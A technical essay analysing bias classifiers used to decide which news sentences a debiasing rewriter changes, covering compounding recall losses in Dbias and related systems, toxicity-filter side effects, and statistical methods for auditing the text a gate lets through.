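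Training MAGPIE on 59 related tasks improved its results on BABE, but its developers did not test it on a data set that was entirely new to it. They also evaluated it on a benchmark of eight kinds of media bias, and it beat the five earlier models on five of the eight. They kept the test sentences out of training, but the model had trained on other sentences from the same benchmark. Testing it on BASIL would not show how it performs on new data either if its training tasks included BASIL's labels, as the task listed under "lexical/informational bias" suggests.

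## Using the classifier to decide what gets rewritten

In some debiasing systems, a bias classifier flags sentences for a second model, the rewriter, to change. The other sentences stay unchanged.

One reason to use a gate is to save computation, because the rewriter is usually the larger and slower model. The BABE classifier trained on human labels flagged 13% of BASIL's sentences, so a rewriter behind it would process only about one sentence in eight. The pipeline in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* also puts a gate in front of its stereotype detector, which is itself a language model, so that only sentences containing a word from a list of group names reach the detector. This gate can miss a stereotype that runs over two sentences, as in the paper's example "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers."

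The other reason is to protect neutral text, since a rewriter may change a sentence that had nothing wrong with it. Pryzant and colleagues' system turned "Activists have filed a lawsuit" into "Critics of it have filed a lawsuit", which is clumsier and arguably no more neutral.

### How Dbias works

Raza, Reji and Ding (2022), in *Dbias*, present a free Python package that detects and rewrites biased news. It works in five steps:

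1. A DistilBERT classifier fine-tuned on MBIC, the data set labelled by crowd workers, judges whether a sentence is biased. Sentences it judges unbiased skip the remaining steps.
2. A second model, based on RoBERTa, marks the biased words in each flagged sentence.
3. The program masks the marked words, which means it replaces them with blanks.
4. BERT, which learned to guess missing words during pretraining, suggests several replacements for each blank, for example five or ten.
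5. The classifier from step 1 scores the new sentences. The program outputs a sentence if its score is below 0.5 or lower than the score of "the previous de-biased sentence".

The paper's main example is the headline "Don't buy the pseudo-scientific hype about tornadoes and climate change". Dbias marks "pseudo-scientific hype", and the neutral version reads "Don't buy the information about tornadoes and climate change". The rewrite removes the loaded phrase but keeps the instruction to readers, which now applies to information on the subject in general and is arguably worse.

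BERT suggests words that are likely in the context, whether or not they are neutral. If a sentence has two marked words, the program fills one blank at a time and leaves the other marked word in place, so one loaded word can influence the replacement for the other. Raza and colleagues assume that the new words will be less biased than the old ones, and only the last step checks this.

### How losses add up across the stages

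The classifier has a recall of 0.74 and the word finder a recall of 0.65. Suppose that the second figure applies to whole sentences and that the two models' errors are independent. For every 1,000 biased sentences, the result would be:

| What happens | Sentences |
|---|---|
| The classifier passes the sentence, and nothing changes | 260 |
| The classifier flags it, but the word finder misses the biased words | 259 |
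| The rewriter receives it with the biased words marked | 481 |

Fewer than half of the biased sentences would reach the rewriter in a form it could correct, even though each model detects well over half of its targets.

The true number could be higher or lower. A sentence that the classifier flags probably contains more obvious wording, which the word finder should also catch more often. But the word finder's recall is probably measured per word rather than per sentence, and a sentence can contain several biased words. If each flagged sentence had two biased words, and the word finder caught each with a probability of 0.65, it would mark both in about 313 of the 740 sentences and at least one in about 649. Many sentences would then have one biased word replaced and the other left in.

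Raza and colleagues do not report how many biased words survive all the stages, but Fan and colleagues measured this on BASIL. They fine-tuned one BERT model to flag biased sentences and another to mark biased words. They first tested the second model only on sentences known to contain bias, then ran the two models in sequence.

| Type of bias | Recall, sentence stage | Recall, word stage | Product of the two | Measured recall, both stages |
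|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 38.6% | 29.3% | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| Informational | 42.9% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the two stages' recalls gives a fairly good estimate of their combined recall. It isn't exact because the separate figures are averages over ten rounds of testing, while the combined figures come from the best model of each kind. Together, the two stages missed 86% of the lexical bias. The word stage scored much better when tested alone because someone had already picked out the biased sentences.

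False alarms also pass from one stage to the next. The Dbias classifier has a precision of 0.76 on data with about 10,000 biased and 7,000 unbiased entries. If the test data had the same mix, the classifier wrongly flagged about a third of the unbiased entries. In ordinary news, where perhaps 10% of sentences are biased, it would flag about four neutral sentences for every biased one. The word finder might mark nothing in some of these neutral sentences, which would leave them unchanged, but a classifier with this error rate still protects neutral text poorly.

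### The same classifier at the entrance and the exit

Dbias uses the same classifier to choose sentences for rewriting and to check the results. If the classifier does not detect a certain kind of bias, it will not select sentences that contain only that bias, and it will also miss that bias when checking rewritten sentences.

Pryzant and colleagues use the example headline "Paul Ryan desperately searches for a new focus amid Russia scandal". Suppose a classifier responds to "desperately" but not to "scandal". It flags the headline, the rewriter replaces "desperately", and the score falls below 0.5. The program then outputs the headline with "scandal" still in it, and the low score wrongly suggests that all the bias is gone.

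Testing several candidates makes a false approval more likely. Suppose every candidate is still biased and the classifier misses each one with a probability of 0.26. The program will then output a biased sentence if even one candidate scores below 0.5. If the errors were independent, the probability of this would be 1 − 0.74⁵, or 78%, with five candidates and 95% with ten. The real figures are probably lower, because the candidates differ by only a word or two and their scores will tend to rise and fall together, but each extra candidate still adds a chance of error.

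The second part of the exit rule is looser still. A candidate with a score of 0.90 could pass because the previous one scored 0.93, even though the classifier labels both as biased. The paper does not specify how the rule applies to the first candidate, or what the program outputs if no candidate qualifies.

Checking the rewrites with a second classifier, trained on different data, would catch some of these errors, but not those that both classifiers make. It would also miss biased sentences that the first classifier passed, because those sentences are never rewritten and so never checked.

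### What the lower scores after rewriting show

Raza and colleagues tested bias detection before and after rewriting:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.735 | 0.690 |
| Recall | 0.784 | 0.704 |
| F1 | 0.759 | 0.697 |
| Accuracy | 0.776 | 0.743 |

They expected these scores to fall and interpret the fall as a sign that Dbias removed bias, because a classifier should no longer find biased words that are gone. But recall would also fall if the sentences were still biased and the new wording made the classifier miss it. Human ratings of the rewritten sentences could have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper reports none.

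The fall is also surprisingly small. If the "after" test compared the classifier's predictions with the original labels, the classifier flagged 784 of every 1,000 biased sentences before rewriting and 704 afterwards. Successful rewriting should have brought that number close to zero, at least for sentences whose final version met the 0.5 limit. Perhaps most rewrites passed under the looser part of the rule, or perhaps the researchers retrained the classifier on the rewritten text. The labels may also have changed, because the scores imply that 45% of the test items were biased before rewriting and 42% afterwards.

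The paper mentions "an increase in precision" after rewriting, but its table shows a decrease. The phrase may mean that Dbias had higher precision than the methods it was compared with. The paper also gives the classifier's recall as 0.784 in one place and 0.74 in another, without explaining the difference. At a recall of 0.784, the classifier would leave 216 of 1,000 biased sentences unrewritten, compared with 260 at 0.74.

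Raza and colleagues also state that Dbias can reduce the bias of a news article by about 50%. This figure refers to the classifier's score for an example article. The score is a probability of bias, so halving it does not mean that half the bias has been removed.

In Dbias, the main fairness result is a rise in the disparate impact ratio from 0.70 to 1.01. In hiring, this ratio compares how often a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group get a good outcome, such as a job offer, and a value near 1 means that both get it about equally often. In Dbias, the outcome is the label "biased", so a ratio of 1 means that the label is equally common in both groups, which would also be true if the system left every sentence biased.

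### The 17,000 sentences

MBIC has 1,700 sentences, each rated by ten people. The paper describes it as 17,000 annotated sentences from about 1,000 articles, but each of those entries is almost certainly one person's rating of a sentence. The paper lists the annotator's age, gender and education for each entry, and a sentence rated by ten people would have no single value for these.

If so, the models learned from a tenth as much text as the paper suggests, and the test scores may be too high. The paper says that the researchers split the data into training and test sets, but not whether they kept all ten ratings of a sentence in the same set. If they assigned 80% of the entries to training at random, the chance that all nine other ratings of a test sentence also ended up in the test set would be less than one in a million, so the model would have trained on practically every sentence in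 the test. It could not memorise one answer for each sentence, because the ten ratings often conflict, but it could learn how most people had rated it.

The data may also contain more than MBIC's original ratings. In *An Approach to Ensure Fairness in News Articles*, a shorter account of Dbias, Raza, Reji and colleagues (2022) mention an extended version of MBIC to which they added some biases by hand. They do not say how many sentences this affected.

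It is also unclear which groups the fairness ratio of 0.70 compares. The full paper treats age, gender and education as protected attributes, meaning characteristics that should not affect how a system treats someone. If these describe the annotators, the ratio compares how often different kinds of people called the news biased. It does not show how the news portrays older people or women, and rewriting a sentence cannot change who rated it. But elsewhere the paper says that the researchers worked out gender, race and language from the sentences themselves.

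The recalls of 0.74 and 0.65 are therefore uncertain, and if the training and test data overlap, the real losses are larger than those in the table of 1,000 sentences. Recall could also fall on articles from other sources, as it did when a BABE classifier was run on BASIL.

### Rewriters without a yes-or-no gate

A system can start rewriting before it has finally decided which sentences need it. Pryzant and colleagues built two rewriters from the Wikipedia edits they collected, and both process every sentence.

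The two-stage version first uses BERT to estimate the probability p that each word is biased. The editing model represents each word as a vector h, and the system changes this to

h′ = h + p · v

where v is a vector learned in training that signals "consider changing this word". A word with a probability of 0.9 gets most of v added to it, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets a little. The editor can therefore still change a word that the detector considered only slightly suspicious. The single-stage version has no separate detector. BERT reads the sentence, and a second network writes the new one.

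The researchers trained the two stages, the detector and the rewriting model, separately and then together, so that the detector could also learn from the rewriting model's mistakes. On 1,000 sentences in which a Wikipedia editor had changed one word, the two-stage version reproduced the editor's sentence exactly in 45.8% of cases and the single-stage version in 44.9%. A simpler system that always deleted the word rated most likely to be biased matched the editor's sentence in 38.2%. When the researchers kept the detector fixed and passed its information to the rewriting model in a more conventional way, the match rate was 37.6%.

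They also paid people to compare the original and rewritten sentences without knowing which was which. The bias score in the table runs from −2 to 2, and a score below 0 means raters found the rewrite less biased. The score for change in meaning runs from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| Text | Bias, two-stage | Bias, single-stage | Change in meaning, two-stage | Change in meaning, single-stage |
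|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −0.47 | −0.42 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Partisan books and magazines | −0.51 | −0.18 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Partisan news headlines | −0.51 | −0.39 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| Donald Trump's speeches | −0.56 | −0.13 | 1.05 | 0.76 |

The two-stage version removed more bias but changed the meaning more. Outside Wikipedia, the single-stage version clearly reduced bias only in the headlines, since its results for books and speeches could be due to chance. An explicit detector therefore seems to help on unfamiliar text. The Wikipedia editors' own versions scored −0.55 for bias and 1.13 for change in meaning, so it may be impossible to remove bias without changing the meaning somewhat.

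Even without a gate, the systems left many biased sentences unchanged. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the output differed from the Wikipedia editor's version, and in 38% of them the system had changed nothing. One of these was the sentence "Existing hot-mail accounts were upgraded to outlook.com on April 3, 2013", where the editor had replaced "upgraded" with "changed".

When the system made a different edit from the editor's, the researchers judged 80% of the results to be valid neutral versions. By their percentages, about 20 of the 50 outputs were acceptable and 30 were real failures, including 19 sentences that the system had left unchanged. The two systems differed from the editor on about 55% of test sentences, so they probably left around a fifth of all test sentences unchanged. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 14% to 28%.

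Every sentence in this test came from a neutrality edit, so a system did not have to detect whether a change was needed. The detector's first choice was still the wrong word in 24% of the sentences. Crowd workers chose the wrong word in 46%.

The two-stage design also lets a person override the detector by choosing which words the editor changes. In the Paul Ryan headline, selecting "desperately" removed that word and left "scandal", while selecting "scandal" did the opposite. This is useful for someone editing one article at a time, but not for a fully automatic system.

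### One model that detects and rewrites

Current language models can detect and rewrite biased text in one step. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit from a group that includes Dbias's lead author. The group fine-tuned two Qwen models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model labels a text as biased or unbiased, lists the biased passages with an explanation and a replacement for each, and writes a neutral version of the whole text.

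They tested both models on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from BABE. GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, judged most of the results.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias reduction | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Biased words found | 85% | 71% |
| Correctly treating unbiased text as unbiased, out of 5 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Avoiding needless edits, out of 5 | 3.97 | 4.44 |

The paper describes the first figure only as the fraction of bias removed. A result of 60% could mean that the model fully corrected six in ten sentences and missed the others, or that it partly corrected every sentence. The first case is much worse for anyone worried about biased text getting through, because four in ten sentences would be as biased as before.

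The smaller model's median score for recognising unbiased text was 2, so at least half of the unbiased samples scored 2 or less. Its average was 3.44, which is possible only if nearly all the samples scored either 2 or 5. This suggests that the judge was giving a yes-or-no verdict. If so, the smaller model wrongly treated about 52% of the unbiased samples as biased, and the larger model about 28%. The scores for needless edits give the same two percentages if the judge gave 3 for a needless edit and 5 for none.

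Combining detection and rewriting in one model therefore still involves a trade-off between missing bias and changing neutral text. The smaller model finds more biased words but also changes more neutral text, much like a classifier with a lower threshold. By comparison, bias-detector wrongly flagged 8.4% of BABE's neutral test sentences, though it had the advantage of having trained on BABE, whereas the two Qwen models were tested on data from outside their training set. A separate encoder in front of such a rewriter might still protect a good deal of neutral text, but any biased sentences the encoder missed would stay unchanged.

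Using a separate model as the judge improves on Dbias, where the classifier in effect assessed its own work. But GPT-4o-mini may miss some of the same subtle bias that the Qwen models miss, and the paper reports no human ratings to check it against. Radwan and colleagues recommend the toolkit as an aid for human reviewers and warn that the smaller models may miss subtle framing.

### Evidence from toxicity filtering

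In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a system relies heavily on a classifier's scores. They tried three methods on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing training documents that Perspective API scored as toxic, using a separate BERT classifier to reject toxic outputs, and using another classifier to steer the model as it generated text.

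Without any of these methods, the model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 44% of non-toxic prompts, with 25 attempts per prompt. Rejecting toxic outputs reduced this to 5%, and combining that with the strictest training filter reduced it to 1%. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, so the improvement was not limited to Perspective's scores.

After strong filtering, however, human raters disagreed with most of the remaining high toxicity scores. With only the strictest training filter, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering had removed much of the text that was actually toxic, so a larger share of the remaining high scores were mistakes. In Dbias, the corresponding mistakes would be low scores for text that is still biased, because the program looks for rewrites that the classifier no longer flags.

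Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about or by minorities. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. The unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about the other ethnic groups compared, and filtering worsened predictions of that text the most. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in English closer to that of white Americans.

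Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, stronger settings widened the gap between African American English and white-aligned English. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high to begin with and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

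They trace the problem to the labelled data. As noted earlier, the annotators tended to rate African American English as toxic. Many of the toxic comments also attacked minorities, so the names of those groups became spurious cues for toxicity.

These models are old, but recent tests of filters show some of the same effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web text. A widely used list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, and one toxicity classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%. The two filters that select for quality had the opposite effect, and the stricter one removed 33% of the mentions of Western women and 45% of those of Western men.

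*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for training data, one of them a word list, and three guardrails (models that block harmful inputs and outputs). The word list and all three guardrails flagged sentences that mention transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences that mention cisgender people. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of needless removals may be lower in ordinary use.

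The same filters also missed harmful text. One guardrail flagged 2,948 sentences in text that all four filters had passed, for toxic content or harmful portrayals of groups. Many of these sentences may be harmless, since the annotators disagreed with most of the guardrails' verdicts.

A bias gate could also treat groups unequally. If it flags neutral sentences about one group more often than those about other groups, the rewriter will alter more of what people wrote about that group. None of the papers on Dbias, Pryzant and colleagues' rewriters or UnBias-Plus reports needless edits by group.

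## Checking the text that the classifier lets through

An operator who wants to know what a gate misses might read some of the text it passed. This rarely reveals a problem, even when the gate misses most of the bias. Suppose 10% of 10,000 sentences are biased, and the gate has a recall of 0.384 and a false positive rate of 0.113, as a BABE classifier had on BASIL:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
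|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 384 | 616 | 1,000 |
| Neutral | 1,017 | 7,983 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,401 | 8,599 | 10,000 |

The classifier misses 62% of the biased sentences, yet 93% of the sentences it lets through are neutral, compared with 90% of the unfiltered text. Someone who reads 20 sentences that it lets through should expect one or two biased ones and has a 23% chance of seeing none.

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a case. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%, although 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. Grossman and Cormack note that people often mistake high precision for high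 recall.

Checking only the flagged sentences does not reveal the biased sentences that the classifier missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any filter. Two collections can have the same flagged text even if all the passed text is neutral in one and biased in the other. An auditor who labels only flagged sentences gets the same labels from both, so no calculation based on those labels can rule out the worse case. The auditor also has to label some of the passed text.

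### Drawing and labelling a sample

Courts sometimes order this kind of check. A ruling in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, published by FindLaw, describes a January 2023 order that required Deal Genius to review a sample of the documents its search queries had left out. The steps below adapt Grossman and Cormack's protocol for legal review to a bias gate:

1. Draw 640 passed sentences and 400 flagged ones at random.
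2. Shuffle them together and remove the classifier's scores and verdicts.
3. Have several trained people label each sentence from a written definition of bias. Show them the rest of the article if the audit should cover informational bias.
4. Calculate the biased share of each sample and multiply it by the number of sentences in the group it came from.

Shuffling matters because reviewers, whatever their motives, judge a document differently when they know which group it came from. Labelling all 1,040 sentences would cost just under €2,000 at BABE's rate of nearly €1.90 a sentence.

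The sample size is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d², where p is the expected share of biased sentences and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. With p = 0.072 and d = 0.02, n is about 640.

Suppose the labellers find bias in 46 of the 640 passed sentences and 110 of the 400 flagged ones. The gate then missed about 618 biased sentences (8,599 × 46/640) and caught about 385 (1,401 × 110/400). Its estimated recall is 385/(385 + 618), or 0.38, with a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.46, so it misses about 54% to 69% of the biased sentences. The margin for recall is much wider than the margin of two points, which applies only to the biased share of the passed text.

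Legal reviewers have often confused these two margins. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), early work used samples of 2,399 documents to estimate the share of unreviewed documents that were relevant to within two percentage points, and the field became fixated on that number. That sample size is based on the worst case, a share of 50%, so it is larger than this audit needs. But it does not give recall to within two points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

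A low share of bias in the passed text is also weak evidence, by itself, that the gate works. If only 1% of all the text is biased, a gate that flags nothing will pass text that is 99% neutral. The operator has to compare the number of biased sentences the gate missed with the number it caught.

Even if a random sample contains no biased sentences, the classifier may have missed some. For a clean sample of n sentences, the 95% upper confidence limit on the biased share is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 640 sentences, that is 0.47%, or about 40 of the 8,599 that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better than simple random sampling, even if the auditor also labels every flagged sentence. For 8,599 passed sentences, a clean sample of about 500 rules out 50 or more misses, but ruling out five or more takes about 3,900.

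The operator must choose the classifier and threshold before seeing the audit labels. Retraining the classifier on the misses makes sense, but the new version needs a fresh audit sample because it has learned from the old one.

### Sampling some sentences more heavily

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, audits its content every day with a weighted sample, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Items with more views or higher scores from a risk model are more likely to be selected. A small constant added to the risk score gives even low-risk items a chance. Each selected item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the uneven sampling does not distort the estimate of how common violations are. Across three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times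 as common in samples that used the risk score as in samples weighted by views alone.

The operator of a bias gate could use the classifier's score in the same way. Suppose the gate passed 8,600 sentences, of which 1,600 scored just below the threshold, and 20% of those 1,600 are biased, compared with 4% of the other 7,000. The auditors label 290 sentences from the first group and find 58 biased, then label 350 from the second and find 14 biased.

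Scaling up each group separately gives 320 + 280 = 600 misses, or 7.0% of the passed text. Dividing 72 by 640 would give 11%, which is too high because borderline sentences are overrepresented in the sample. The margin of error falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 points, but the auditors find 72 missed sentences instead of about 45, which gives the operator more examples to learn from.

The low-scoring group still needs a large sample because it contains almost half the misses. Rare topics also need extra sentences. A simple random sample of 640 sentences would include only about 13 on a topic that makes up 2% of the passed text, too few to show whether the classifier fails on that topic.

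### Estimating the bias from the flagged share

If an operator knows how often a classifier makes each kind of error, the share of text it flags can be converted into an estimate of how much is biased. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. Let θ be the true biased share, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The flagged share p consists of the biased sentences caught and the neutral ones wrongly flagged:

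p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − f)/(r − f)

The gate in the example flags 14% of the text. With its real error rates on this text, the formula gives the share of biased text as (0.14 − 0.113)/(0.384 − 0.113), or 10%, which is correct. If the operator instead uses the rates measured on BABE (a recall of 0.772 and a false positive rate of 0.09), the result is (0.14 − 0.09)/(0.772 − 0.09), or 7.3%. The operator would also believe that about 2% of the passed text is biased, when the true figure is 7%.

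*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula remains valid when the base rate changes, provided the error rates stay the same. The BABE classifier's recall halved on BASIL, so its benchmark error rates do not meet that condition.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the wrong error rates distorts the estimate more as r − f shrinks. This difference is 0.68 with the BABE rates but only 0.27 on the new text, where an error of one point in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by more than three points. In one of Fiedler's tests, a judge graded two language models' answers to biology questions and was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.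 Someone comparing two newspapers with one set of error rates could make the same mistake.

If people check the classifier's labels on the text being studied, they don't have to rely on error rates measured on other text. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police logs, used human review to correct a language model's labels. The correction lowered the estimated share of incidents with evidence of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%.

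With a weak classifier, though, the correction adds little once people have labelled a random sample. If 1,000 random sentences are used to estimate the error rates, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about 7.7 points for the example gate, compared with 1.9 points from counting the biased sentences in the same sample. Lee and colleagues found that the correction beats direct counting only when the judge is accurate enough, and none of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was.

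Prediction-powered inference starts from the share of all the text that the classifier flags and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels in the sample. A refined version gives less weight to the machine labels when they are less informative. For this gate, it would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 5%.

### Other checks and what they miss

An operator can plant sentences known to be biased in the input, count how many the classifier catches, and remove all the planted sentences before publication. Repeating the test with the same sentences would quickly reveal a faulty software update. The test measures recall only for the kinds of bias that someone thought to plant, and real bias may be harder to catch. For example, Horych and colleagues' classifier, trained on 34,000 labels from language models, flagged 66% of sentences with added loaded words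 but had a recall of only 50% on the news articles in BASIL.

The same classifier could also recheck every sentence the gate passed, whereas the exit check in Dbias covers only rewritten sentences. If the classifier and the gate made independent errors, the classifier would catch about 309 of the 616 biased sentences the gate missed and wrongly flag about 1,170 neutral ones. If it caught every biased sentence the gate catches and some more, it would catch only 118 of the missed sentences. The real number is probably between 118 and 309, because BABE examples guided the labels for both. Comparing their outputs cannot show how many biased sentences both miss.

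A large language model can read the whole article, so it may detect informational bias that a sentence classifier cannot. But language models have biases of their own. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Each model had to pick the better of two answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99% to 42%. The language models from 2026 were less biased, but both kinds of model tended to fail on the same prompts, so combining them may correct fewer errors than expected. Well-calibrated decision models could still be biased, so their probabilities were not a safeguard.

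Language models can also help with the audit. At Pinterest, a model labels the daily sample, and people check a random subset of its labels. The company reports that these labels are almost as accurate as human ones and cost about 95% less. An operator of a bias gate would first need to show that a model accurately labels the bias the gate is meant to catch. It is far from certain that a model can do this for subtle cases.

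Whatever the second check finds must also lead to action. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality gate on a system that takes food orders. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 separate defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model judge had noted a suspected fault in 125, but the gate did not use these notes and failed none of them. Rogan and Gladen's formula cannot recover the true defect rate when the gate flags nothing.

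Having people review uncertain sentences helps catch misses near the threshold. In the weighted sampling example, people who read all 1,600 borderline sentences could find about 320 of the 600 misses. The other 280 have low scores, so nobody would review them.

Tracking the flagged share over time takes almost no work, but the share can stay the same while the classifier gets much worse. On BASIL, the BABE classifier missed biased sentences but raised enough extra false alarms to flag about as many sentences as expected. A change in the flagged share is a good reason to run an audit, but audits are still needed when the share is steady. Pinterest instead tracks the results of its labelled samples. When the results jump, it labels the same items again and has experts check the most influential ones before accepting the change as real.

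### Setting the threshold from the costs

An audit shows how many errors a threshold causes on the operator's own text. Horych and colleagues published results for only one threshold per classifier, but their three classifiers can stand in for a strict, a medium and a lenient setting. The table applies the classifiers' error rates on BASIL to 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are biased. Every neutral sentence sent to the rewriter counts as a needless edit.

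| Option | Misses | Needless edits | Cheapest if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite nothing | 1,000 | 0 | Fewer than 2.6 needless edits |
| Trained on 3,000 human labels | 616 | 1,017 | Never |
| Trained on 34,000 model labels | 498 | 1,313 | 2.6 to 5.5 needless edits |
| Trained on 3,000 model labels | 304 | 2,386 | 5.5 to 22 needless edits |
| Rewrite everything | 0 | 9,000 | More than 22 needless edits |

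Each limit is the number of extra needless edits divided by the number of misses avoided. For example, moving from the classifier trained on 34,000 model labels to the one trained on 3,000 adds 1,073 needless edits and avoids 194 misses, or about 5.5 edits per miss. The classifier trained on human labels is never quite the best choice, although the difference is trivial at around 2.6 edits per miss.

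These figures assume that the rewriter fixes every biased sentence it receives. If it fixes only half of them, catching a sentence is worth half as much, so all the limits double. A miss would then need to be at least 5.2 times as bad as a needless edit for any of the gates to be worth using.

Operators who cannot quantify the harm of a miss can instead limit the share of all text that is missed bias. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend listing the possible settings in advance, auditing each one and choosing the one that flags the least text among those that meet the limit. They compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval for that share, and widen the interval to allow for testing several settings. Suppose the limit is 5%. With 640 passed sentences audited per classifier, the upper ends would typically be about 8.4%, 6.9% and 4.5% for the three classifiers, so only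 the third, which is the most lenient, would meet the limit.

### When the auditors disagree

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's main results assume that every audit label is correct. Human labels of bias are far less reliable than that, and mistakes about neutral sentences matter most because neutral sentences are so common. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations, where false positives distort the estimate more than misses do.

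The level of agreement between BABE's annotators implies that one annotator mislabels about 18% of sentences, if all sentences are equally hard. If 7% of the passed text is biased, a single auditor with that error rate would report 23% as biased. A majority vote of five such auditors would still give about 11%, and a larger sample would not correct the overestimate. These figures are only illustrative, because auditors may make fewer errors on plainly neutral text, but labelling error could easily exceed the two-point margin from sampling.

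Grossman and Cormack estimate that two equally qualified reviewers label about 30% of documents differently. To allow for this, they suggest having two independent teams label the same sample, then scoring both the second team and the automated system against the first team's labels. If a classifier had a recall of 0.38 and the second team 0.45, much of the classifier's apparent failure would come from disagreement about what counts as bias. If the second team's recall were 0.80, most of the misses would be the classifier's errors.
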